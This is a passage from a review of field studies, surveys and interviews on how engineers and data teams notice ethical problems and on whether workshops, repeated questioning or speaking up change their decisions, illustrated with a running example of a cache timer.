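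Written commitments can also become obsolete. Shortly after one workshop, a corporate restructuring changed the scope of the team's project, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. The facilitators had also encouraged the team to make a company-wide presentation and an internal website. The presentation interested neighbouring teams, and the website kept discussion of the product's ethical implications going. Lange and colleagues count this as a success. It spread awareness, but they do not report that it changed a design.

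Part of the difficulty is turning discussion into tasks. A member of one of Widder's teams complained that good discussions among colleagues rarely become something the company can act on. Specific wording helps. A promise to clear every cached copy within an hour gives engineers a change to make and testers something to measure, whereas nobody can check a promise to take deletion seriously. But a team can only make the more specific promise if someone has already mentioned the cache.

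## Field studies inside laboratories and a city government

A facilitator usually meets a team shortly before a workshop and sees little of it afterwards. Google's facilitators could report that junior engineers spoke up in the afternoon, but they had not heard what those engineers said to each other the week before. They also had only scattered information about what the teams did with their commitments. A researcher who spends weeks or months with a team can learn whether people discuss ethical matters without a workshop and whether concerns raised in one lead to changes.

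Field studies are better evidence of what people say and do than of what they know. If nobody mentions a cache timer during three months of observation, the developers may not know about it, or they may all know about it and think it too ordinary to mention.

### Three months in an engineering laboratory

Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics as a rare bird*, wanted to watch engineers make ethical decisions during ordinary work before trying to improve those decisions. They chose a university laboratory with about 70 members, from undergraduates to professors, who worked mainly on materials and mechanical engineering. It seemed a good place to listen because many members shared an open area and people joined discussions of projects that were not their own. One morning the professor in charge asked a student in passing how his work was going. The student opened a file, others gathered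 round the screen, and they argued about what the results meant.

One researcher visited from late September to mid-December, every day in the first week and then about once a week at different times. She also attended meetings and training sessions. She recorded 19 activities in which members interacted, and they never raised ethics.

The researchers had many chances to raise ethical questions. One team was developing an electrical device that would exchange signals with the nervous system. Its members talked a lot about how to explain the device to the doctors they worked with, but not about the tests on people that they knew they would have to run, or about what patients would have to pay. When a group of doctors and engineers presented an idea for editing genes, the audience asked many questions about the technology and its uses, but nobody asked whether some uses might be wrong.

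Lee and colleagues compare ethical discussion to a rare, shy bird. Safety rules limited the observer's access to two of the laboratories, and members may have discussed ethics in private. Still, her visits covered far more ordinary conversation than any of the workshop reports did.

The researchers were listening for discussions of ethics. If a software developer had mentioned that a cache keeps its copies for three days, they would probably have recorded it as technical talk, although an ethics workshop needs this kind of fact. The study is therefore stronger evidence about whether people recognize that a technical fact matters ethically than about whether they mention such facts. Members of this laboratory seem to have shared technical knowledge freely, even across projects. An organizer there may have less need to get people talking than to bring in someone who will notice when a technical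 remark matters ethically.

### A single interview and a single discussion

Waiting had not worked, so Lee and colleagues interviewed 15 members who volunteered. They asked what each member was working on, why, how else it could be done, and whom it might affect. These four questions come from socio-technical integration research, in which a social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory and regularly questions researchers about their decisions, usually for about 12 weeks. Lee and colleagues held only one interview with each engineer to influence them as little as possible.

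The members explained their projects in detail. They said they were doing the work out of curiosity, because they wanted to make a particular material, or because they had just joined a project. Most could not name another way of doing the work. They thought it might affect other researchers, funders, companies, customers and patients. Lee and colleagues report that none of the engineers mentioned harms or people's rights, though one said that ethical limits on implanting devices in the body left few alternatives. When the interviewer steered them towards ethics, most said that their project would eventually help people. Only one person raised ethics at length without prompting, a business associate who was helping to set up a company around a patented idea. He talked about managers whose decisions put engineers in an uncomfortable position.

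Lee and colleagues then tried a group discussion based on the Toolbox, a format meant to help researchers from different disciplines understand each other. Participants say how far they agree with a list of statements and then discuss the results. The team added statements about engineers' responsibility and the social effects of their products, surveyed the laboratory, and invited six of its best-connected members, three of whom had worked in industry. The facilitator reported the laboratory's answers and asked for opinions without giving any. The group talked willingly for an hour, so indifference probably does not explain the earlier silence. Lee and colleagues think the engineers did not see ethics as part of their daily work.

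During the discussion, one participant argued that people who design to a set of specifications should not be held responsible for the consequences. Another interrupted, "They're not being told." This participant said engineers get only the information they need for their own part and usually do not see the full picture. The participants concluded that responsibility lay with managers, who make the final decision. They added that anyone who works for a company implicitly approves of its aims, so the choice of employer may be the only crucial ethical decision an engineer makes.

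Gogoll describes dispersal as an obstacle for people who might otherwise do the right thing. In this discussion, it also served as an excuse. It can be both, because a company may really withhold the information. Whether the engineer tries to find out would be one sign of which it is in a given case. A developer can truthfully say that nobody told him what the company promises its users, even though the privacy notice is on the website. A workshop that supplies the missing facts takes this excuse away, which may give people who rely on it a reason to stay quiet there.

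This was one conversation among six people, and the survey may have influenced it. The participants' argument was much like a survey statement they had already considered, which excused engineers because nobody can foresee all of a design's long-term effects.

### Engineers on a robot project

In *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, Sorenson (2019) reports similar reasoning in industry, where no survey had prompted it. Sorenson spent five months with the engineers on a Danish project to develop an industrial robot. The engineer who oversaw robot development at one institute said that ethics was something you mark "not relevant", and mimed ticking the box. Others thought of ethics as physical safety, which regulations already covered, or as the question of whether robots eliminate jobs.

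Sorenson then told them stories about the consequences of other robots, and the engineers remembered stories of their own. One had heard about a shipyard robot that welded pipes at right angles. Workers sabotaged it because this difficult welding had paid better than the simpler work left to them. Another had helped automate the typing of measurements into a machine that bends sheet metal. Three years later the workers were still typing the numbers by hand, because it made them feel they had produced the part themselves. Both engineers acknowledged that considering the workers beforehand might have prevented the problem.

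The engineers brought up these facts when given a concrete example, but not when asked about ethics in general. But they did so in an interview with a researcher, and Sorenson does not report that they later discussed the facts with their colleagues. They also denied being responsible. Developers pointed to the firms that install robots, installers to the customer, and others to the government, which wants more robots in industry.

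Many of the engineers believed that ethical questions belong at the start of a project, when somebody decides whether to build the robot. But Sorenson saw them make decisions throughout the project, and they returned several times to which lights should show the operator what the machine was doing. They did not think of these as decisions, and they discussed them in terms of how the machine worked rather than how it affected the operators. A workshop at the start of the project would have come too early to address the choice of lights.

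### Questions at the point of decision

Socio-technical integration research, in its full form, is designed for small decisions. Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, tried it with doctoral students in molecular biology at Delft in the Netherlands in 2008 and at Arizona State University in 2009. He followed four students for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory, where he watched experiments, attended meetings and discussed decisions. He interviewed four other students, who served as controls, only at the beginning and the end.

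The discussions followed a protocol that divides each decision into four parts. The table shows how the protocol might apply to the cache while the developer is still choosing the timer.

| Part of the decision | What the questioner asks | What the developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | What are you trying to achieve? | Faster pages and fewer database queries |
| Considerations | What matters in choosing? | Server load, and how out of date a profile may be |
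| Alternatives | What else could you do? | Keep copies for 24 hours, or clear them when a user deletes the account |
| Outcomes | What will happen as a result, and to whom? | Some people will see old copies for up to three days |

The developer could give all these answers without thinking of any of them as ethical. Schuurbiers's questions were often just as ordinary. He asked students whether they would repeat a gel run, which separates molecules such as DNA by size. Repeating it takes time and money, but the students' answers also showed what they thought their supervisor expected and how thoroughly they believed a result should be checked. His thesis on the same studies, *Social Responsibility in Research Practice* (Schuurbiers, 2010), mentions another consideration, whether a journal's reviewers would accept the data. Asking why a freezer was locked led to a discussion of safety rules,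 and asking about a confidentiality agreement could lead to one about the influence of private investors.

Schuurbiers concluded that researchers deal with values all the time without calling them that. Lee and colleagues' finding looks like the opposite, but they waited for people to bring up ethics, whereas he asked about a particular step and drew out the values himself.

The best example of something that stayed hidden until Schuurbiers asked is a student's reason for choosing a mouse gene over a human gene, when either would have worked in his micro-organism. The student had discussed the choice with his supervisors only in technical terms, such as how well each gene would function and whether it was available. He told Schuurbiers that he had chosen the mouse gene partly because he felt uneasy about putting "a piece of human in a micro-organism", though he said he had thought about this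 only subconsciously. If his supervisors had later switched to the human gene for a technical reason, they would have overruled his objection without knowing that it existed.

### What changed in the laboratory

Most of the changes Schuurbiers reports were practical. One student rechecked his work and found a calculation error, which he attributed partly to the questions and partly to preparing for a meeting. Another looked at the diagram Schuurbiers had drawn of his project and realized he had taken on too much.

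The most visible change concerned safety. Schuurbiers had noticed students putting on two pairs of gloves to protect themselves from acrylamide, a harmful chemical, and then opening cupboards without taking off the outer pair. When he described this at his last group meeting in one of the laboratories, a heated debate followed, mostly about lab coats, which the rules required and nobody seemed to wear. A few days later several members were wearing them. One wrote that he had long meant to wear his but had expected raised eyebrows, and that he decided to do so when he saw a colleague in a lab coat, because he would no longer be the only one.

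This student already knew the rule and the danger, but he had no one to join him. An outsider made it easier to go first by saying in front of everyone what they all knew, without adding new information or vocabulary.

The discussions of larger questions, such as whether the research benefited society, led to no directly observable change in practice. Schuurbiers values them because the students examined assumptions they had taken for granted.

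The controls could have shown how much of this was due to the questioning, but Schuurbiers quotes them only from the beginning of the study and does not report their answers in the final interviews. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the four students he questioned changed their thinking more than the other four, who had also progressed in their doctorates by then.

Schuurbiers also found that the students became interested in wider questions only after the conversations had proved useful for their research. He was a guest, and he notes that a guest cannot let criticism disrupt good relations with the hosts. This constraint may matter little when the issue is lab coats, but it would matter much more for an observer who discovers that a company is breaking a promise to its users.

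### The same questions in a company

Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, used the method at DSM, a Dutch multinational that makes nutrition products and materials. The company assigned them five researchers, who were free to refuse. All five were working on a micro-organism that would make a product from renewable materials instead of oil. Flipse interviewed each of them 12 times between October 2009 and March 2010. He added economic considerations to the protocol because they strongly influence company decisions.

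In the first interview, the lead geneticist said he had not met any ethical issues in the past year. In the last interview, he named genetic modification and said he had discussed it extensively with Flipse. The other four also gave fuller answers at the end. These answers show they had learned from the conversations, but not whether any of them would recognize a problem Flipse had never mentioned.

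The geneticist's attempt to speak at a conference gives more evidence about uptake. The business department had stopped him from presenting his results, which he at first thought would be good for science and for the company's reputation. While discussing the refusal with Flipse, he began to consider the commercial reasons for it, and he decided to lobby for the next conference. By the last interview he had permission to speak, and he now explained that the company needed to convince the market that its process was greener than a competing one. He had learned which reasons his managers accepted, and a developer with a concern about a cache would also need to know this.

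Flipse had meanwhile raised the matter with the executives and the team leader, so it is unclear whose input was decisive. The message the geneticist wanted to share also made the company look good. Sustainability came up in conversations with most of the participants, and it was the product's main selling point. None of Flipse and colleagues' examples involves a fact that would embarrass the company or cost it money. They had signed a confidentiality agreement covering sensitive technical details, which might have kept them from publishing such a case.

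At first, four of the five researchers saw the interviews as something extra, but by the end all five considered them part of their job. This study had no control group either.

### From the poster to the backlog

The best account of what happens after a workshop comes from Rattay and colleagues, who studied the government of an unnamed major European city. The city had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data, and its ethics experts had developed a workshop to help technical teams apply it. One researcher spent five weeks on site with two teams in late 2023 and joined meetings online before and after. She worked with the teams as a designer, conducted 13 interviews, and attended 30 team meetings and 15 other sessions.

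In the workshop, a team works through a poster the size of a tablecloth in four steps:

1. The team says what its project is and whom it is for. Even people who have worked together for a long time are often surprised by each other's answers.
2. It connects the manifesto's values to the project.
3. It rates itself on each value and lists the risks where its scores are low.
4. It thinks of ways to reduce those risks, ranks them and writes a brief, which it can cut off the poster and hang up by its desks.

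An expert leads the first workshop. The team then repeats a shorter version for each new project, and one member makes sure this happens.

Rattay and colleagues describe a team that planned its work in three-week sprints and took its tasks from a backlog, a running list of things to do. A data scientist on the team, whom they call Nadine, knew that nobody would work on an idea that existed only on a sticky note, so after each workshop she rewrote the ideas as backlog tasks.

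One project was a route planner for people with impaired mobility. In the workshop, somebody had suggested designing for a second imaginary user with more complicated needs. Nadine had to decide what to do first, and whether finding out what such a user needs should be a separate task. She also wrote into the task that a designer should take part, because she worried that somebody would forget. The workshop had not decided this, and a facilitator who collected the posters would not have known about it, but Nadine thought that who works on a task would shape the project quite a bit.

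Colleagues then reviewed each other's work and pointed out when a task was not really finished. They appreciated what Nadine did, but she disliked her title, saying, "if you call me Ethics Owner, it is just too much on my shoulder." A team that relies on one person like this could easily lose the practice if that person left.

Rattay and colleagues focused on how the work felt, so they do not report whether the second user changed the finished route planner. Their account shows how an idea can get from a poster into a plan, a step Google's facilitators had also found important, but not how often ideas get further.

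### What the builders noticed

The same team provides the clearest example in these field studies of implementation knowledge with ethical consequences. To help wheelchair users, it had developed a model that used images to measure how much of the pavement's width was left clear by trees, signs and roadworks. After building the model, the team realized that it could also identify badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots. The city could use it to fine their owners, even if a flowerpot was in nobody's way or there was nowhere else to leave a bicycle.

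The people who knew what the model could detect were best placed to see its potential for misuse, and they did not need a lawyer or a wheelchair user to point it out. Rattay and colleagues do not say whether a workshop prompted the realization, but the team had been practising this kind of question. The team took care to make the potential for misuse known, but it remained worried because it also wanted to be open about its models and perhaps share them, which would let others decide how to use them.

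Some doubts came up only after a session had ended. During a workshop on the route planner, the team agreed that the city would have to change its streets to live up to the manifesto, and added a note about sending its data on obstacles to officials. The next day, Nadine wondered whether an app that guided people around the obstacles would take pressure off other departments to remove them. This was arguably the most serious objection anyone raised to the project, and the researcher would have missed it if she had left when the facilitator did.

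### Stress that has nowhere to go

Other departments had not been through the same process. After the release of ChatGPT, many wanted AI to make their work easier. "They just want the benefits and they don't want to think about it," the team's leader said. Senior managers wanted a version of ChatGPT for city staff. In an ethics workshop, again when going through the backlog, and again when planning a sprint, the team asked who the tool was for and why they were building it. They kept running into confusion about the project's aims.

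The city had lawyers to check whether a project was legal and managers to sign it off. The team's project manager described projects that meet all the regulations, "but still, your gut feeling says that it's not a great idea". The team felt responsible for raising such doubts but had no authority to act on them, and major political choices were not for civil servants to make. According to Rattay and colleagues, nobody was wilfully ignoring the team. Colleagues respected its expertise, but the team had no obvious place to take its doubts. This differs from the discounting that Gogoll describes, in which listeners doubt the speaker.

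Rattay and colleagues call the result moral stress, a term from management research for the anxiety people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. It resembles moral distress in nursing, which nurses suffer when a lack of time or a hospital's policy prevents them from doing what they think is right. Members of the city team were frustrated and constantly suspected they were doing something wrong. In the first week, one told the researcher, "You can tell us what we are doing wrong!" Rattay and colleagues see the discomfort as a sign of growing ethical sensitivity rather than failure.

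They worry that people who get no relief will protect themselves by narrowing their view of their responsibilities. If they are right, a workshop that helps people notice problems could lead them to notice fewer later, unless someone with authority responds. The team they studied had not reached that point. Its members were kind to each other and kept holding workshops.

### One session or many

The single interviews in Lee's laboratory and the weekly ones at Delft and DSM used versions of the same method. Most of Lee's engineers had no answer when asked once what other ways there were to do their project. Schuurbiers's students could discuss alternatives, but he asked about a particular experiment they had just done, and he came back the next week. The difference may be due to the repetition, the concrete questions, or the trust he had built up. None of these studies tried both approaches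 with similar teams, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

*From Affect to Action* (Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein, 2020) gives a good example of what coming back can achieve. Smolka had joined a trial in France testing whether meditation helps older people age well. Participants watched short videos of people suffering while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Smolka noticed that the most distressing videos seemed to show mainly disabled people and people in African and Arab countries, and told a doctoral student that this troubled her. The student replied that an ethics committee had approved the task, that other studies had used it, and that most participants had not remarked on it.

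A facilitator running a single session might have left with that answer, but Smolka kept raising the subject over three months, and the scientists began to discuss it as a possible bias in their measurements. They suggested adding videos of other kinds of suffering and said they would take the bias into account in their analysis. Gogoll sees turning an ethical concern into a technical one as a way of weakening it, but here it gave the scientists a reason to care. Still, a statistical correction does not answer the objection that the videos present life in poor countries as suffering. Smolka and colleagues report what the scientists intended to do, but not what they did in the final analysis.

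Repeated questioning need not take participants more time than a workshop. Flipse recorded about 60 hours of interviews with five people, or 12 hours each, roughly the length of a two-day workshop. The questioner has the harder job, because they must interview people one at a time and understand the work well enough to ask useful questions. A company with 500 developers could not do this for everyone, but it might be worthwhile for the few teams that handle the most sensitive data.

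All these studies are small, and most of the participants were willing. Lee's interviewees volunteered. Rattay and colleagues worked with two teams but wrote about the one that kept using the city's workshop, which they call a best case. Organizers can learn from it what difficulties remain when a team is committed, but little about how a reluctant team would behave.

The observers influenced what they saw, often on purpose. Scientists developing a 3D manufacturing technology often asked Hausstein, who was questioning them, whether their answers were "correct". When Fisher, who developed the method, presented his plans to an American engineering laboratory, a senior researcher asked how he could be sure he would not be manipulating people. Like Google's facilitators, Schuurbiers, Flipse and Smolka were also judging their own work. Lee's observer had come to study ethics and so had the least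 reason to find it missing, which makes her report of silence about it more convincing than a report of success would have been.

One Delft student suggested that every doctoral project should include someone from outside the faculty who has the work explained to them by the researcher and "would only have to ask: why?" A software company could try this with little effort by having a developer from a neighbouring team ask the four questions whenever somebody proposes a new default setting. That colleague would know enough about caches to ask which screens read from one, but might not question a 72-hour timer, having set a few themselves.

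## Interviews and surveys on what happens to concerns once raised

Rattay and colleagues could follow ideas from a poster into a backlog because one of them worked alongside the team. Surveys and interviews lose that detail, but they reach far more companies and let researchers ask people directly whether anyone acted on their concerns. The answers rely on memory and come mostly from the people who raised the concerns, so they usually give only one side of a dispute.

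### Whether speaking up affects the product

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 people who work on software, most of them developers, data scientists, testers or project managers. They recruited respondents through a paid online panel in August 2024 and January 2025. Only respondents who said their employer's software raised ethical issues answered the questions about speaking up.

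| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Their employer's software raised ethical issues | 123 of 217 (57%) |
| They felt that their opinions on these issues were valued | 75 of 123 (61%) |
| They could rarely or never intervene | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| They rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues | 23 of 122 (19%) |
| Giving their views rarely or never influenced the product | 31 of 116 (27%) |

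Nearly three quarters of those who answered the last question thought speaking up had made a difference more often than "rarely". This is hard to compare with Gogoll's invented example, in which one in three recognized problems shapes a decision, because Olson and colleagues counted people rather than problems. Someone who won one argument in five could reasonably say that speaking up sometimes worked.

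People who gave their views more often also said more often that those views influenced the product (correlation 0.585). Speaking up repeatedly may increase a person's influence, or people may stop speaking up once they see that nothing happens. A single survey cannot show which explanation is correct.

Some respondents described small technical facts similar to the cache timer. They mentioned a feature that let administrators see clients' passwords, and eight said companies encouraged teams to gather more user data than they had disclosed. In these cases, someone had already connected what the system does with what the company tells its users.

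Women were more likely than men to feel that their opinions counted, and Black respondents more likely than white ones, which is the reverse of what Fricker's account of prejudice would suggest. But more than half the respondents were either white men from richer countries or Black women from poorer ones, so the survey cannot separate the effects of sex, race and country. The pattern may reflect differences between workplaces in the two groups of countries rather than sex or race.

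### What companies want from stakeholders

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the expectations for stakeholder involvement in official guidance with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, surveyed 130 people who develop AI, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Twenty-six of the 29 organizations hoped participation would shift some power over decisions towards affected people, and 22 hoped it would help anticipate risks.

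When asked why they involved stakeholders in a particular system, 58 percent of the practitioners chose understanding stakeholders' needs, 48 percent chose better usability, and 11 percent chose giving a say to the people the system affects. About a third said their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11 percent involved any of them. Companies would rarely invite a third party such as the person in hiding, whose address a colleague's account might expose. Most contact with people outside the company was prototype or usability testing, done after the company had decided what the system was for.

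When asked who decides which stakeholders to involve, 44 percent of respondents named the development team, 35 percent the top executives, and 14 percent a person responsible for ethics. So a developer who wants to include a support agent may often be able to arrange it.

Getting a response to a concern is harder than raising it. Eight of the ten interviewees said that their company's commercial interests could conflict with what stakeholders revealed, and seven said that the findings might contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group. As he told it, his managers were prepared to do "a bit" if the matter led to bad press and hurt the company's numbers. He gave no indication that they doubted him, but their concern was the effect on the company. He also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", which would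 distort a workshop's findings before any decision maker saw them.

The interviewees had volunteered, and nearly all described themselves as mediators who pushed for stakeholders' interests against commercial constraints. Their managers might have described some of these events differently.

### What has changed since the first interview studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. Early studies often described developers who had never thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their work. Later ones describe specialized roles, people who know about these issues, and fairness tests that some teams run routinely. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also saw a shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

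More than 120 of the 161 studies nevertheless mention that companies do not give this work priority. Rakova and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2021 about principles that organizations endorsed but did not turn into design decisions. The complaint has persisted as awareness has grown, which is some evidence against the view that recognizing ethical problems is the main obstacle. The evidence is limited because someone can know that privacy matters and still not notice a privacy problem in a 72-hour timer.

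The review also strongly supports the other side. More than 120 of its 161 studies report that even people assigned to responsible AI work lack the knowledge or training for it. At least 80 studies must therefore report both problems, and practitioners evidently do not see them as competing explanations.

Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 people from ten organizations, including engineers, product managers, designers and policy staff. They asked questions such as "Can you describe a situation when you encountered problems in sharing your values?" Both top-down rules and bottom-up initiatives burdened particular roles, and conflicts between values made matters worse. The interviewees also used ten "value levers", Katie Shilton's term for activities that start a conversation about values during ordinary design work. Varanasi and Goyal had recruited people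 who were already trying to uphold such values, so the conflicts arose among colleagues who cared about them.

An earlier study by Deng and others found that designers and programme managers often coordinate between functions. Many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to translate the company's goals into a form engineers could build, a problem that incentives alone would not fix.

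Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers about building software from modules. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes their finding that engineers take responsibility only for the components they directly control. Do-Ngoc and Carmel heard similar views in later interviews. One developer said that ethical questions belong to whoever applies a technology, because its creator can never know the application. Another interviewee, asked about the use of investigative data, left the matter to the courts. The developer's argument is reasonable for uses no one can foresee, but it does not apply to a component whose purpose everyone on the team knows.

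### Safety and silence

So far the people in these studies spoke. Management research has two ideas about those who do not.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake, without being embarrassed or punished. Amy Edmondson measured it in 1999 in 51 teams at a manufacturing company by asking members how much they agreed with seven statements, for example that the team often holds mistakes against people. Teams with higher scores did more to learn, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors. Researchers still use versions of her scale. *Safety First* (2026), on the use of AI tools at work, averages 11 statements, including "I feel safe offering new ideas, even if they aren't fully-formed ideas." A developer could agree with that and still not mention the cache, because offering a rough idea is easier than telling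 a manager that the company has broken a promise.

In a theoretical article without new data, Morrison and Milliken (2000) described organizational silence as a company-wide phenomenon. They argued that managers often fear criticism and believe that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. Such managers keep decisions at the top and create few ways to hear from employees. Employees then compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and even confident people stop speaking up.

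It matters to an organizer whether people stay silent out of fear or because they think speaking up is pointless. A friendly facilitator may make a team feel safe for an afternoon, but this does little for people who remember that last year's concerns never got an answer. The 19 percent in Olson's survey who rarely or never told senior colleagues about their concerns may have had either reason, and the survey had no question to distinguish them.

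*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes employees of leading AI developers who gave both reasons. According to the appeal, many insiders do not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One employee expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The appeal comes from campaigners, who probably chose telling quotations, so it shows that such views exist but not how common they are.

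Less is known about remedies. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026), a review of published studies, lists practices that researchers associate with psychological safety, including supportive leadership, agile routines and regular feedback. It calls for studies that follow teams over time, because it is still unclear which practices work, and for whom.

### Known, believed and overruled

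Gogoll attributes the failures to facts that people cannot see or refuse to believe. A simpler rival explanation is that decision-makers know the fact, see why it matters and believe the speaker, but choose not to act because acting would cost money or because the person objecting has no power to make them.

The best evidence on what happens to concerns once raised comes from *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 115 software engineers on six continents whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on, what they did and how it ended, and then interviewed 21 of them. The concerns ranged from the military use of software to a sign-up form that stored people's keystrokes before they submitted it. Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns by how much of the employer's business each one called into question, and this largely predicted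 how hard a concern was to resolve.

The engineers' concerns ranged from a possible software error to the nature of the business itself. One engineer reported a possible error in software for construction cranes when crane accidents had been in the news and everybody was on edge. The company carried out a big investigation and traced the problem to a data entry mistake. Another engineer suggested making a virtual reality product usable with one hand and offering different skin colours, and was told that "nobody asked for it". An engineer at a payday lender objected to the business itself and told the interviewer, "It's not really a concern you can raise."

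None of these engineers seems to have lacked the words to express their concerns, and the crane engineer's employer found the concern credible. The cases differed in how much the employer stood to lose by agreeing. Widder and colleagues found that worries about money or immigration status limited what people dared to do. They conclude that ethics programmes should spend less effort on helping people spot issues and more on helping them gain the power to resolve them, collectively if necessary.

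IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers by the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, and 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. The regret implies that these developers recognized a problem with their work, though perhaps only after its release.

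Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews include a case where an organization's purpose matched the ethical concern. The organization runs a chatbot for people who may be exploited, and designed it on the assumption that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses, and resets a session after two hours without activity. The organization thought carefully about how long to keep data, the same kind of setting as the 72-hour timer, because it exists to protect these users. Charities also face pressure, however. Another interviewee observed that the customer of a non-profit project is the donor, "not the beneficiary".

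A similar pattern appears in the six named cases that the AI Whistleblower Initiative has examined. All six people used internal channels before going outside, and some change at the company followed each time. Shane Jones, for example, warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualized pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market but later updated some of its safety features. Publicity makes it harder for a company to do nothing, whether or not the original warning is correct. Still, these cases are known because they became public, and outside attention may also have made the warnings easier to believe.

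*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers and activists about which ethical claims colleagues accept as legitimate. Work that relied on automation and numbers gained some authority. A developer who reports that the cache held 4,000 deleted profiles last week will probably be more persuasive than one who describes a single frightened user, although the second may have the stronger moral case. The form of a claim would matter little if managers only weighed costs, so this finding is closer to Gogoll's credibility problem.

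### The concerns that interviews leave out

The interviews favour the explanation from power partly because participants can report only the concerns they noticed, not facts they never saw as ethical. Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns, which was the right way to learn what happens to concerns once people have them. But this means that every story they collected begins after the interpretive deficit has been overcome. They also say that their sample cannot show how common any concern is.

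Olson's survey has the same gap. Eighty-eight respondents said that their employer's software raised no ethical issues, and they skipped the questions about speaking up. Some of them surely work on harmless products. But the group would also include a developer who thinks of a cache timer as a performance setting, who would then be missing from the figures on whose concerns are heard. Only about a third of respondents said that it was always clear how their code would affect users, which suggests that such developers exist.

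Interviewers could get better evidence by asking about technical facts before ethics, as Schuurbiers did in the laboratory. Few researchers have tried anything similar. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work while questioning them, and two were controlled experiments.

### Telling the explanations apart

Gogoll responds to the incentive explanation in his discussion of principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about delegating work to better-informed people. The theory predicts that the better-informed side will hide information when its interests differ, and its proposed remedy is better contracts or monitoring. He objects that this does not fit dispersed and partly tacit knowledge, which may not reach the decision even when the developer is willing to speak and the manager is willing to listen.

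Gogoll's argument is a good reply to the claim that developers conceal what they know, but a weaker one to Widder and colleagues, whose engineers raised concerns and were overruled. A manager may also overrule an engineer in good faith, for example to ship on time because the company has to meet payroll. Gogoll shows that a gap can exist without conflicting interests, but not how much of the actual gap arises that way.

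The two causes may also reinforce each other. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues from public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft that competition can reduce the influence of ethical review while leaving it formally in place. He draws on research into "ethical fading", in which people lose sight of moral considerations as they concentrate on goals such as growth. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) similarly reports practitioners who "move fast and scale" against their own ideals of fairness, and attributes this partly to deadlines that narrow moral reasoning. If they are right, an incentive may keep developers from seeing a problem, and interviews would record that they didn't see it but not the incentive behind it.

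Some situations would still separate the explanations, because they predict different things.

| Situation | If people fail to see or credit the fact | If incentives override it |
|---|---|---|
| The problem costs almost nothing to fix | It often survives for years | Someone fixes it soon after hearing of it |
| The overlooked fact would benefit both users and the company | People miss it about as often as a costly one | The company takes it up far more often |
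| Managers get a clear explanation, and costs stay the same | Many decisions change | Few decisions change |
| Acting becomes cheaper, and nobody explains anything | Few decisions change | Many decisions change |

The second row comes from Gogoll's claim that organizations miss ethical opportunities for the same reasons they miss harms. The crane bug, which the company was eager to hear about, seems to support the incentives explanation, but it is one case. New laws could help test the last row, since staff often cite legal risk to win resources, but people also learn from a law what to look for. Deng and colleagues found that many European practitioners had learned to think about privacy from the EU's data protection rules.

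An experiment could vary the speaker's job title and the repair time separately. Managers would read the same warning about a cache, but some would be told it came from a developer and others that it came from a privacy lawyer, and the repair would take either an hour or a month. If the job title changed their answers as much as the repair time did, Gogoll would have strong evidence for attenuation. Because these managers would not be committing anyone to a real month of work, the researchers should also review the concerns raised at a company over the past year and ask the people who ruled on them what they knew at the time.
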